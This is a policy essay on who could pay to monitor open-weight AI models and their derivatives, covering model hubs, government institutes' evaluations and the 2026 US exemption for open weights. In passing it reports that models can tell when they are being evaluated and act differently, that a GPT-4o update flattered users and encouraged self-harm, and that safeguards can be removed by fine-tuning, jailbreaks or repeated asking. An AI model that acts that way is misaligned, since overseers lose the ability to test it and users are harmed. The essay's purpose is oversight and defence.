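# Who could be paid to monitor open AI models continuously

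## What it would mean to watch open models continuously

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run on a strong enough computer. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine what it can do. A large language model has billions of them. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss are well-known open-weight models. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and users reach it over the internet. "Open-weight" is a looser term than "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a definition of open-source AI, also asks developers to describe their training data in detail, and many who release weights do not.

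Most open models reach their users through model hubs, which are websites that store models for download. Hugging Face is the main one, and others include ModelScope and Civitai. The hubs also carry derivatives, which people make by altering a released model, called the base model. They may fine-tune it by training it further on new examples, merge it with another model by combining their weights, or quantize it by storing its weights at lower precision so that it fits on a cheaper machine.

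Continuous monitoring means repeatedly tracking and testing released models and their derivatives, rather than testing each model once at release. No institution now has the funding to do this across the field. Governments, hub operators, developers, insurers and philanthropists could each pay for it in principle, but choosing among them has to start with what the work involves.

### Why developers lose sight of their models

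Requests to a closed model pass through the developer's servers, so the developer can check who its customers are, look for signs of misuse, block some answers and close accounts. It can also withdraw a bad version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases on this point. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that was being downloaded from Hugging Face over 3 million times a month when the paper was written. OpenAI could stop offering the file, but copies already downloaded would still work.

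Running a downloaded model also sends nothing back to its developer, who does not learn who is using it, for what, or with what changes. Some developers publish a filter alongside the weights, a separate program that screens questions and answers for harmful content, but users can leave it off. Fine-tuning can also remove the safeguards in the weights themselves. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models for this purpose. They also report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A modified model may pass between several people in several countries before it does any harm, which makes it hard to say who is responsible.

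### How many models there are

The fullest count is in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025). The team, which includes several Hugging Face employees, used the hub's internal logs to reconstruct its weekly download history from June 2020 to August 2025. The history covers 2.2 billion downloads and 851,000 of the 1.88 million models the hub offered when the team collected the data. The paper's introduction gives 1.7 billion downloads instead, with no explanation for the difference.

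Automated software repeatedly downloads some files that nobody uses, so Longpre and colleagues counted one download per user per day and dropped every model with fewer than 200 downloads in total. The remaining models account for 97.6% of downloads. This cutoff is sensible for studying who holds market power, which was their question, but it is less suitable for safety monitoring. About a million models fell outside the sample, and a harmful derivative needs only a handful of users. The team also left out models that were no longer public when it gathered the data, so the history would not include any model the hub had already removed for breaking its rules.

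Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, follow far fewer models, but much more closely. Since early July 2025 they have recorded Hugging Face's download totals every day, and they use these to analyse about 1,500 prominent language models released since ChatGPT. For November 2023 to July 2025 they relied on monthly figures that Hugging Face gave them for the leading developers. They count every request for a model's files as a download. They exclude image generators and embedding models (which turn text into numbers for search), and their counts miss downloads from other hubs and any copies that a company makes on its own servers after downloading once. By March 2026 the models they track had reached 2.04 billion downloads, six times the figure a year earlier, though elsewhere the report gives "over 3 billion" for the same models and period.

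The two projects arrive at similar totals, one from 851,000 models of every kind over five years and the other from 1,500 language models over little more than two years, in large part because they define a download differently. Their figures should therefore not be added or subtracted, and both show trends better than they show use. The number of models depends just as much on the counting rules. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, used a Stanford catalogue of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt, and counted 418 released between January 2018 and February 2025, including closed ones. A list of models to watch could reasonably have a few hundred entries or close to two million, and the cost of the work depends heavily on its length.

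Some trends in these counts would affect a monitor's work. Companies accounted for about 70% of downloads up to 2022 and 37% in 2025, according to Longpre and colleagues, while individuals with no stated affiliation rose from 17% to 39%. Three groups that mainly repackage other people's models to run on ordinary hardware (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) took over 22% of recent downloads. Lambert and Brand exclude such repackaged files from their count of derivatives to avoid inflating it. A safety monitor would need to include them, because Casper and colleagues list quantization, which this repackaging often involves, among the changes that can impair a model's safety.

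The base models are changing too. By Lambert and Brand's count, 1% of new language-model derivatives were built on Qwen in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026, so much of what a Western monitor would follow now descends from one Chinese company's models. The share of downloads going to models with disclosed and available training data also fell, from 79% in 2022 to about 39% in 2025.

### What a test at release leaves out

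A developer tests a hypothetical language model called Heron, which has 8 billion parameters, and finds that it refuses nearly all harmful requests and is poor at writing attack code. The developer publishes the weights on a Monday. The test results apply only to those weights in the setting tested. By Friday, a stranger has fine-tuned Heron on a few hundred examples of compliant answers and uploaded the result as Nightjar. Nobody has tested Nightjar, and because its weights differ from Heron's, the refusal rate in Heron's documentation doesn't show how often Nightjar refuses harmful requests.

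Heron itself can also become more capable with no change to its weights. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model trained without material on biological threats could still answer questions on the subject when given a textbook or a scientific paper. They also cite work in which a little fine-tuning and longer reasoning raised a model's performance well above the advertised level. Someone who tests Heron in March cannot try a technique published in September.

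A developer might reduce the need for continuous monitoring by fine-tuning its own model before release, as a criminal would, and publishing how dangerous the worst version turned out to be. If that version is harmless, other people's modified versions should rarely be dangerous. OpenAI did something like this for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten of the most downloaded model families released in 2025 and found a tampering test only for gpt-oss, although they caution that developers may not report all their work. They also doubt that such a test can be complete, because a fine-tuning attack can vary in its data, length and learning rate, and trying every combination would cost too much. Safeguards built to resist tampering have so far withstood only several hundred training steps of attack by outside teams. Even an attack that takes thousands of steps may need only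 minutes and tens of dollars.

Worst-case testing is still useful because it would help a watcher identify which base models deserve the closest attention. But it cannot show which derivatives people later made, how far those spread or what anyone did with them.

### The five tasks

Monitoring Heron after that Monday would involve keeping an inventory, tracing derivatives to their base models, retesting capabilities and safeguards, collecting reports of misuse, and warning those who can act.

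The inventory begins with Heron's page on Hugging Face. The watcher records the uploader, date, licence, download count and a digital fingerprint of the file, then looks for copies on ModelScope and elsewhere. It has to return regularly because Hugging Face publishes download figures only for the past 30 days, and a missed month is hard to recover. Longpre and colleagues needed the company's internal databases to get older figures. The watcher also needs to keep the entries for models that have since disappeared. After a month, the inventory holds 140 models with Heron listed as their parent.

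Nightjar is missing from the list of Heron's descendants because its uploader left the base-model field blank. Hugging Face lets uploaders tag a derivative with its base model, and Lambert and Brand rely on these tags, but the tags are accurate only if uploaders are honest, and spam distorted their figures for June 2024 even after filtering. People can check the most popular models by hand. Longpre and colleagues paid trained annotators $25 an hour to fill in details such as derivation for 2,875 of the most downloaded models, which account for about half of all downloads. For less popular models, the watcher would turn to lineage inference, which means working out from a model's weights or behaviour which base model it descends from. This takes little computing power for two models but does not yet scale to a whole hub. In this case it correctly links Nightjar to Heron, and the watcher adds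 Nightjar to the list.

The watcher now runs the tests on Nightjar that the developer ran on Heron. These are the sort of tests that government institutes already run on individual models. It finds that the refusals are gone but the skill at writing attack code is unchanged. Heron alone has 141 derivatives, and the hub may receive thousands of new uploads every day. The watcher cannot test them all, so it has to choose, perhaps by number of downloads or by looking for uploaders who advertise the absence of safeguards. It also retests Heron whenever a better method of drawing out capabilities appears.

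In June the police in one country arrest a man for fraud and find a copy of Nightjar on his laptop. A bank in another country has been receiving scam letters in a similar style. The police and the bank don't know about each other's cases, and neither has an obvious place to report its own. A watcher that collects reports of misuse can take both, and it can use the fingerprint in its inventory to match the file on the laptop to a known model. The bank's letters are harder to trace, because text seldom shows which model produced it. These reports will always be incomplete, so a low number of them is weak evidence that a model is harmless.

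The last step is to warn those who can act. Hugging Face can remove Nightjar from its hub, but this doesn't affect copies people already have. A cloud company that offers Nightjar can stop. Heron's developer can change how it trains the next version, and the bank can adjust its fraud checks. Each needs different information, some of it in private, because a public notice that Nightjar will answer anything would also advertise it.

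### What NIST found about monitoring systems in use

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to an official survey of these difficulties. It is document AI 800-4 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), written for the institute's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Rao, Keller and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025 with more than 250 participants from government, industry and research, and reviewed 87 papers. Their evidence therefore records what practitioners think, taken from notes, and does not measure how often each problem occurs.

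Testing before release has limits. It takes place in controlled settings, the same model can give different answers to the same question, and some models have behaved as though they could tell when they were being evaluated. Monitoring after release has problems too. Participants said it lacked trusted standards for what to measure and how. Developers, hosts and service providers each hold only part of the information. Each incident database applies its own criteria, and participants complained that what gets recorded depends heavily on news coverage. Outside evaluations are often done only once.

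All of this concerns a system run by an identifiable organisation, such as a bank's customer-service assistant. Rao and colleagues explicitly exclude the wider ecosystem, including how models spread, so they do not cover tracking a million files across several hubs. They do mention open weights as a barrier to capturing large-scale effects. One participant called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract", and several of the papers they reviewed attribute this difficulty to the lack of a central body that could monitor how people use the models. The problems a bank has with its own assistant can only get worse when the operator is unknown.

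The workshops did not settle how often monitoring should happen either. "Does continuous really mean continuous?" one participant asked, and NIST (2026) still listed the right cadence as an open question in the notice that accompanied the document's release on March 9. For open models, it seems reasonable to collect download counts every day, as Lambert and Brand do, because this is cheap. Retesting costs far more, so it makes better sense to do it in response to events, such as a derivative's sudden popularity, a new method of attack or a credible report of harm.

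### Four measures for comparing candidates

Rao and colleagues also leave open who should do the monitoring. The obstacles that their participants described do suggest what to ask of any institution that might take it on or pay for it, and four measures cover most of the ground:

- Incentive: whether the payer gains from good monitoring, and goes on gaining after public attention has moved elsewhere.
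- Capacity: whether the institution has, or could soon get, the staff, computing power and access to data that the five tasks need.
- Independence: whether the watcher can publish a finding that embarrasses its payer, or the company that supplies its data, and still have a budget the next year.
- Legal authority: whether the law lets the institution demand information, inspect a model, order its removal or charge somebody for the work.

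Incentive comes first because participants raised it repeatedly. They saw no reason for customers to pay extra for monitoring and little reason for anyone to report incidents. Much of the information a monitor would want is also proprietary. On capacity, they mentioned the cost of computing, the difficulty of hiring qualified people, and the especially high cost of testing models on long tasks. On independence, one participant asked how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance checks when so many compliance failures occur.

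Legal authority matters more for some monitoring tasks than for others. A watcher without legal powers could list Heron's public derivatives, trace most of them, test them, and receive reports from the bank and the police. It could not make a hub hand over old download logs or make anyone act on its warning about Nightjar.

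## The case for government AI safety institutes

A government can pay for monitoring out of taxes, whereas private companies have little reason to fund it alone, because a warning about Nightjar would help every bank and hosting company, including those that had paid nothing. Two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and NIST's CAISI, already do part of this work by testing leading models, open and closed, for dangerous capabilities. CAISI tested DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi models before it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* uses the new name.

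Government testers can also use knowledge that outsiders lack. Some of what makes an answer about nerve agents or power grids dangerous is secret, so a charity testing Heron would have to guess at it. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a public description of the centre's duties, lists the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies among the centre's partners for designing and running tests. The centre leads only unclassified evaluations. It also oversees Testing Risks of AI for National Security, a group drawn from several agencies. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that this group will assess models before their release.

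The institutes also have unusual access to closed models. Anyone can download and test an open model, but it is hard to judge fairly how far it trails the best closed models, because those often refuse the relevant tasks. CAISI has tested non-public versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with their outer safeguards switched off.

A public body is also well placed to receive reports and pass on warnings. The police force and the bank that each came across Nightjar would probably trust it with details of their cases, and it can warn companies through channels they already follow, such as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

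### What became of the 2024 proposal

In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, advised the US government to do something close to continuous monitoring. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, concluded that the evidence neither justified restrictions on open weights nor ruled them out for the future. It therefore recommended that the government collect evidence about what open models can do, evaluate that evidence against "thresholds of concern", and possibly act on the result through policy. An appendix supplied a monitoring template.

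The thresholds distinguish this plan from a testing programme. If an agency decides in advance which results would justify a response, it is harder to accuse the agency of bias when it responds, or to ignore it when it asks for a response.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had called for the report, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Part of the report's advice survived in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The plan assigned CAISI to evaluate frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) for national security risks, Hansen reported in *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews*. CAISI has since collected considerable evidence about open models' capabilities and a little about their spread. Its reports compare models with one another but do not set a level at which the government would act.

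### How the institutes have tested open models

CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, shortly after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released it. The evaluation used eight benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, covering cyber skills, software engineering, general knowledge and mathematics. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones. CAISI also compared downloads from Hugging Face. In its first month, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many as DeepSeek R1 had in its first month, and under 5% as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss. A monitor should record adoption figures like these, although a single figure after one month is weak evidence of how widely a model will be used later.

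In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, from another Chinese developer, on nine benchmarks in five areas. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with American models about two months old. CAISI found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had fixed its benchmarks before seeing any results, and it included tests with unpublished questions, which DeepSeek could not have trained on. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. This comparison is a good argument for a public tester, because a developer has little reason to publish one like it.

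CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also covered safeguards. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, and CAISI thought it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. The model refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers added publicly known jailbreaks (wordings designed to get round refusals). But it refused none of ten tasks that involved turning a software flaw into a working attack and were not overtly malicious in their wording. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did. However, none of the 31 public methods CAISI tried could hijack it with malicious instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries or documents.

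UK AISI's work has concentrated on cyber attacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. It also gave each model ten attempts at attacking "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack takes 32 steps, which the institute thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

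On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated network, it got as far as Opus 4.5, a closed model Anthropic released just under seven months before it. From these results, the institute estimates that leading open models trail by 4 to 7 months on cyber skills, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. The network has no defenders, and UK AISI calls the network result weaker evidence because the institute has few such networks and cannot tell whether a model stalls for lack of hacking skill or lack of long-term planning.

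The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together. Moonshot launched the model on July 16, 2026 and planned to release its weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* came out on July 23, so defenders had a few days' notice. K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. On a separate set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never managed to run code of its choice on the target, which the strongest models did in about half of cases. The testers could run only a few evaluations because of how K3 was hosted, so they called their results preliminary.

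### Why the two estimates of the gap differ

The institutes measured different things, so their estimates of eight months and 4 to 7 months don't necessarily conflict. UK AISI looked only at cyber skills. It found the closed model whose scores were most similar to the open model's and counted the months between their releases. CAISI combined results from five areas into a single score for each model, and it compared American models with Chinese ones rather than closed models with open ones.

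CAISI's score comes from item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each question *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of answering correctly is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a question has an even chance of getting it right. CAISI finds the capabilities (θ) and difficulties (δ) that best fit all the recorded answers, then rescales the capabilities so that 400 points correspond to ten times better odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of getting any given question right were about 14 times better.

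Brand and Lambert, who also compile *The ATOM Report*, objected to how CAISI arrived at this result. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, argue that three of the nine benchmarks produce most of the gap. CAISI's own figures bear them out:

| Benchmark | Area | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench | Software | 44% | 60% | 78% |
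| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro is well behind Opus 4.6 in the first three rows and close to or ahead of it in the other six. CAISI weighted the five areas equally, and the cyber and abstract reasoning areas have only one test each. If the weights applied to these nine benchmarks alone, the first three rows would account for half the score. CAISI also ran only part of the cyber benchmark on DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated the rest.

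The eight-month figure may still be right. All three models score above 90% on the mathematics tests, so any real difference would have to show up on harder ones. PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used are also the two tests that DeepSeek was least likely to have trained on. But the figure clearly depends on which tests are included and how much each one counts.

Brand and Lambert's other complaint applies to most testers. CAISI gave the models simple tools and a fixed budget, whereas programmers use them inside elaborate software that the models have learned to work with. Better tools might raise every model's score, and it is hard to predict which would gain most. The two critics disagree about how far ahead closed models are, with Lambert thinking the lead is larger than Brand does.

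Estimates from other sources are similar. Brand and Lambert cite a general index from the research group Epoch AI that puts the gap at three to seven months. Epoch's more recent figure for cyber skills alone is six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The institutes also agree when they test the same model for the same thing. Both found GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 lagged by about six months overall, less than it estimated for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

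A monitor can use these numbers as a rough forecast. In April 2026, UK AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen so far, in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the gap of 4 to 7 months had held, open models with the same skills would have appeared between August and November. UK AISI cautions against reading its results this way, because they do not show whether open developers can repeat those jumps.

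### What the tests leave out

These tests all cover a few flagship models near the time of release. Between September 2025 and July 2026, CAISI published five evaluations centred on open-weight models, including the one it ran with UK AISI.

Derivatives are the largest omission. CAISI states that it did not test any version of GLM-5.2 with the built-in safeguards removed, and it warns that its refusal results show only how easily people can misuse the model through prompts. UK AISI got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. It plans to keep evaluating leading open-weight models but does not mention their derivatives. The closest either institute came to testing a derivative was CAISI's use of a compressed copy of GLM-5.2. CAISI chose that copy because Z.ai appears to serve it to its users, and checked that compression had not noticeably reduced performance.

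Some results carry over from a base model to its derivatives. If an institute had measured how well Heron writes attack code, a bank could have used the result to estimate how well Nightjar writes it, but not to predict the skill of a derivative trained specifically to attack computers.

The test results also go out of date quickly. UK AISI says it probably underestimates open models slightly, because it did not look for the prompts and tools that would get the most out of each one. Both institutes keep older models in their charts for comparison, but that is not the same as retesting them months later to see what people can now do with them. CAISI's July report, for example, still used DeepSeek V4 Pro's estimated cyber score from the spring.

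A programme that picks models for their general capability will also miss the small models behind the best-documented harm. NTIA found that most of the open models capable of making sexual images of children, or of adults who had not consented, had fewer than 10 billion parameters. One of its examples, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, has 860 million, compared with 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Developers had built fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 into apps.

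UK AISI has shown that it can work on a larger scale by studying 177,000 AI agent tools, which are programs that let a model do things such as search the web or edit files. Cataloguing these tools is similar to keeping an inventory of models. An inventory of 177,000 models could easily include Heron's 141 derivatives, though it would cover less than a tenth of the models on Hugging Face. The study makes it plausible that the institute could run an inventory if it were asked and paid to do so.

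### What the institutes can spend and demand

Neither institute gives its budget or staff size alongside its test results, and NIST's description of the US centre's duties doesn't include them either, so it is difficult to say how much more work either institute could take on.

Computing does not seem to be the main constraint for any single test. UK AISI estimates from the developers' list prices that one attempt at the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models. Ten attempts with GLM-5.2 would therefore cost less than $500. The main expense is paying the people who build the networks, write the private questions and interpret the results.

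CAISI has sought outside help with some of this work. Early in 2026 NIST asked companies whether they could host newly released open-weight models for CAISI at short notice, without keeping any of the test data. By July CAISI was running GLM-5.2 on servers it rented. It also worked with Scale AI on a set of 600 chemistry questions, which Scale has used to test about 30 leading models. A larger programme could buy more help of this kind, although a contractor that also sells its services to developers would itself need oversight.

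Both institutes depend largely on cooperation, and neither has powers over developers like those of the EU's AI Office. The British government created UK AISI inside a ministry in 2023, without an Act of Parliament. The US centre's duties, as listed by NIST, include making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

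An institute's weak powers matter less for open models than for closed ones. A closed developer can refuse access, but a government can simply download weights that are already public, as CAISI did when it got GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face. Powers would matter more for getting a hub's private records or enforcing a warning. The government also has some influence as a customer. NIST notes that CAISI has agreed with the federal purchasing agency to help evaluate AI before the government buys it.

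A bigger weakness is that an institute without a statute can change direction when the government changes. The Biden administration set up CAISI as the US AI Safety Institute, and it has since been renamed. A monitor's records are useful only if it keeps the same ones for years, and an annual budget and a mandate that ministers can rewrite do little to ensure that.

### The 2026 order and its exemption for open weights

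The US government had an obvious chance to bring open models into regular testing in 2026. In early June President Trump signed an executive order calling for a framework under which companies would voluntarily submit advanced models for review before release. The order followed Anthropic's warning in April that Mythos was good at finding weaknesses in software. (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, date the order to June 2, while other coverage has June 3.)

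Officials presented the framework to companies at the White House on August 4. It is not public, so accounts of it come from people who attended or were briefed. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and defines neither term. The government gets 30 days to review a model before release. Under one clause, nothing in the framework may be read as restricting open models after their release.

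Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, gave the administration's reasons at a conference in Las Vegas, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. He said that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, and that formal regulation would strangle the industry and be out of date within 48 hours. The first reason is relevant, because a 30-day wait might put off a small developer that releases its work for free. The second does not explain the exemption, because the framework is voluntary. If voluntary review is tolerable for closed models, it is hard to see why it would strangle open ones. Lobbying probably also influenced the decision. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended open models in public and met Trump and two cabinet members the week before the meeting.

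Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. He has an interest in the outcome because Anthropic sells closed models that compete with free ones. MacCarthy (2026) makes a more detailed case in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had reached an outside company's systems during a security test, and Meta planned to release the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that releasing the weights is no reason to exempt Muse Spark 1.2 from the testing expected of Muse Spark 1.1.

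The usual objection to testing an open model's safeguards is that people can remove them in minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their answers. This underrates the difference, since a closed developer can watch for such attempts and close the account. He argues more convincingly that a ban would take a dangerous model out of ordinary use, because most companies get their models from hubs and large cloud providers, which American law can reach, though determined criminals could still find the model.

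A simpler reason to include open models is that a capability test does not depend on safeguards lasting, and a review before release is the developer's last chance to decide not to publish. Under the exemption, CAISI can still test open models after release, but the government does not get the 30 days' warning it gets with closed ones.

According to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open models to the framework later. But CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10, and policy then moved towards companies checking themselves. On September 29 six companies signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and outside audits, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as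 voluntary. Officials met the signatories on December 3 and announced deadlines for hiring auditors and convening board committees. None of the deadlines reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* concerns open weights, so the exemption seems to have lasted through the year.

Government testers are valuable partly because of their secret knowledge, but that secrecy can also keep their findings from the people who need them. A bank preparing for Nightjar, for example, cannot use a report it is not allowed to read. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that officials might need to classify a test but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

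### Whether rivalry with China affects the tests

The US centre has reasons besides public safety for choosing what to test. NIST has told it to evaluate "adversary" systems and how widely people adopt foreign ones, and to look for foreign influence and hidden flaws in adversaries' models. The centre is also supposed to defend American technology against burdensome foreign regulation and help secure American dominance of international standards.

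All five of CAISI's evaluations of open-weight models concerned Chinese ones. One explanation is that the strongest open models have lately been Chinese. Americans also use them. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a congressional report in which open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60% of American requests through the routing service OpenRouter in August 2026. But by CAISI's own figures, gpt-oss, an American model, had more than twenty times the downloads of Kimi K2 Thinking in its first month, and CAISI used it only as a comparison in its evaluation of Kimi. A monitor that chose models by how many people use them would have given gpt-oss its own report.

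Rivalry also shows in the choice of what to measure. CAISI tested how often Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and found 26% agreement in Chinese and 7% in English. NIST published similar findings about DeepSeek in September 2025. These findings have little to do with attacks, weapons or fraud, though a company choosing a chatbot may well want them. The same staff could have spent the time on derivatives of open models.

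The reports sometimes present Chinese models as weaker than their test results show. CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber skills and mathematics. The two models tied at 40.0 on one of its two cyber benchmarks, but Kimi scored 50.5 to DeepSeek's 36.7 on the other, a large gain. The joint report on Kimi K3 opens with how far the model is behind the American frontier, and only much later describes the model's one complete attack on the simulated network, which may be the most important result for a defender.

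CAISI's measurements look sound. It reported GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking, which reflects well on Z.ai, and UK AISI's separate tests produced similar results on the model's cyber skills. Such outside checks are a good reason to involve more than one government. Involving several might also help with warnings. By Lambert and Brand's count, Alibaba's Qwen is now the base for most new language-model derivatives, so many of the faults a monitor found would be Alibaba's to fix in its next release. The company would probably take a warning more seriously from several governments than from one that calls its models an adversary's.

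## The case for model hub operators

Hugging Face has had a copy of Nightjar since the Friday the stranger uploaded it, while a government institute would have to go looking for it. The company knows which account uploaded the file and what else that account has published. It also has internal records that outsiders cannot get, including the older download figures that the public site leaves out. It could compare Nightjar's weights with Heron's within hours of the upload, before many people had copied Nightjar.

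A hub can act on the same day too. According to ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms of service, Hugging Face's content policy allows it to remove a model, close the uploader's account or take the milder step of "unranking", which presumably makes a model harder to find. A government would need legal powers to do any of this, whereas Hugging Face needs only its own terms. The company also reserves the right to act against content outside its listed categories if advances in AI create new risks, according to ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*.

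A hub cannot see how people use a model once they have downloaded it. In 2025, GitHub, which mainly hosts computer code, told Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, that it did not run the models people shared and so could not detect their misuse. eSafety published the correspondence as *Log 200 Document Set* (2026). GitHub had an interest in saying this, because it was arguing that Australia's rules for model distribution platforms did not apply to it. eSafety rejected that argument, but the technical point is correct and also applies to Hugging Face, except where customers run models on the company's own paid hosting service.

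### What happens to a new upload

Hugging Face scans every file in a model's repository, the folder that holds the model and its documentation, each time somebody changes it. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, this can take a few minutes. One scan uses ClamAV, an ordinary antivirus program. Another checks for dangerous instructions in pickle files. Many AI files use the pickle format, which stores data as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. A file's author can add an instruction to run any program, so just opening a stranger's model could infect the user's machine. The scanner described in Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* reads the instructions without carrying them out, lists the outside software they call on, and highlights anything suspicious.

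Security companies also scan models. Much of the code inside models is harmless, so JFrog's program examines any code it finds to judge whether it is malicious. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that the firm has scanned four million models on Hugging Face. Cisco says that ClamAV can now detect dangerous code in pickle files, which it could not do when Hugging Face wrote its guide to pickle scanning. These scans still make mistakes. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns that some models marked "Dangerous" on Hugging Face are harmless and that some malicious ones are not marked.

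Nightjar passes every scan because its files contain no hidden code. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* advertises JFrog's product as detecting "malicious behavior" in models, but the phrase refers to what code in the file would do to the user's computer, not to how the model answers questions. Even when a scan finds an infected file, Hugging Face's documented response is to warn visitors and advise the owner to remove the file.

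The uploader also supplies the metadata, and Hugging Face accepted Nightjar with its base-model field blank. Owners can choose to gate a model, so that people must share their contact details or wait for approval before downloading it. Gating suits a laboratory that wants to know who has its work, but someone who has removed a model's safeguards in order to share it has little reason to use gating.

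After that, Hugging Face depends heavily on its users to report problems. Anyone can report a repository as an ethical or legal problem, and according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, the report opens a public discussion. Other users can then add evidence and the owner can reply. But a public complaint that a model like Nightjar will write scam letters also advertises it to scammers. The bank or the police would do better to use the company's email address for private reports.

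Of these steps, only a user's report is likely to draw on the model's answers, because someone who has tried Nightjar can describe what it wrote. None of the steps Hugging Face documents involves the company running an uploaded model to see how it responds. The company used to test models' capabilities for a public leaderboard, but it has since closed the leaderboard.

The scans do show that a hub can check every upload automatically, and a behavioural test could start the same way. It would cost more, because the hub would have to run each model on expensive chips instead of just reading its files. A sensible first version might send a few dozen harmful requests to any model whose description advertises missing safeguards or whose downloads rise suddenly.

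### Rules on models without safeguards

Hugging Face built its content policy around consent. Its *Announcing our new Community Policy* applies consent both to what users see and to how content represents people's identities. The policy bans sexual content involving minors, non-consensual sexual content and the publication of private information, as listed in ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*.

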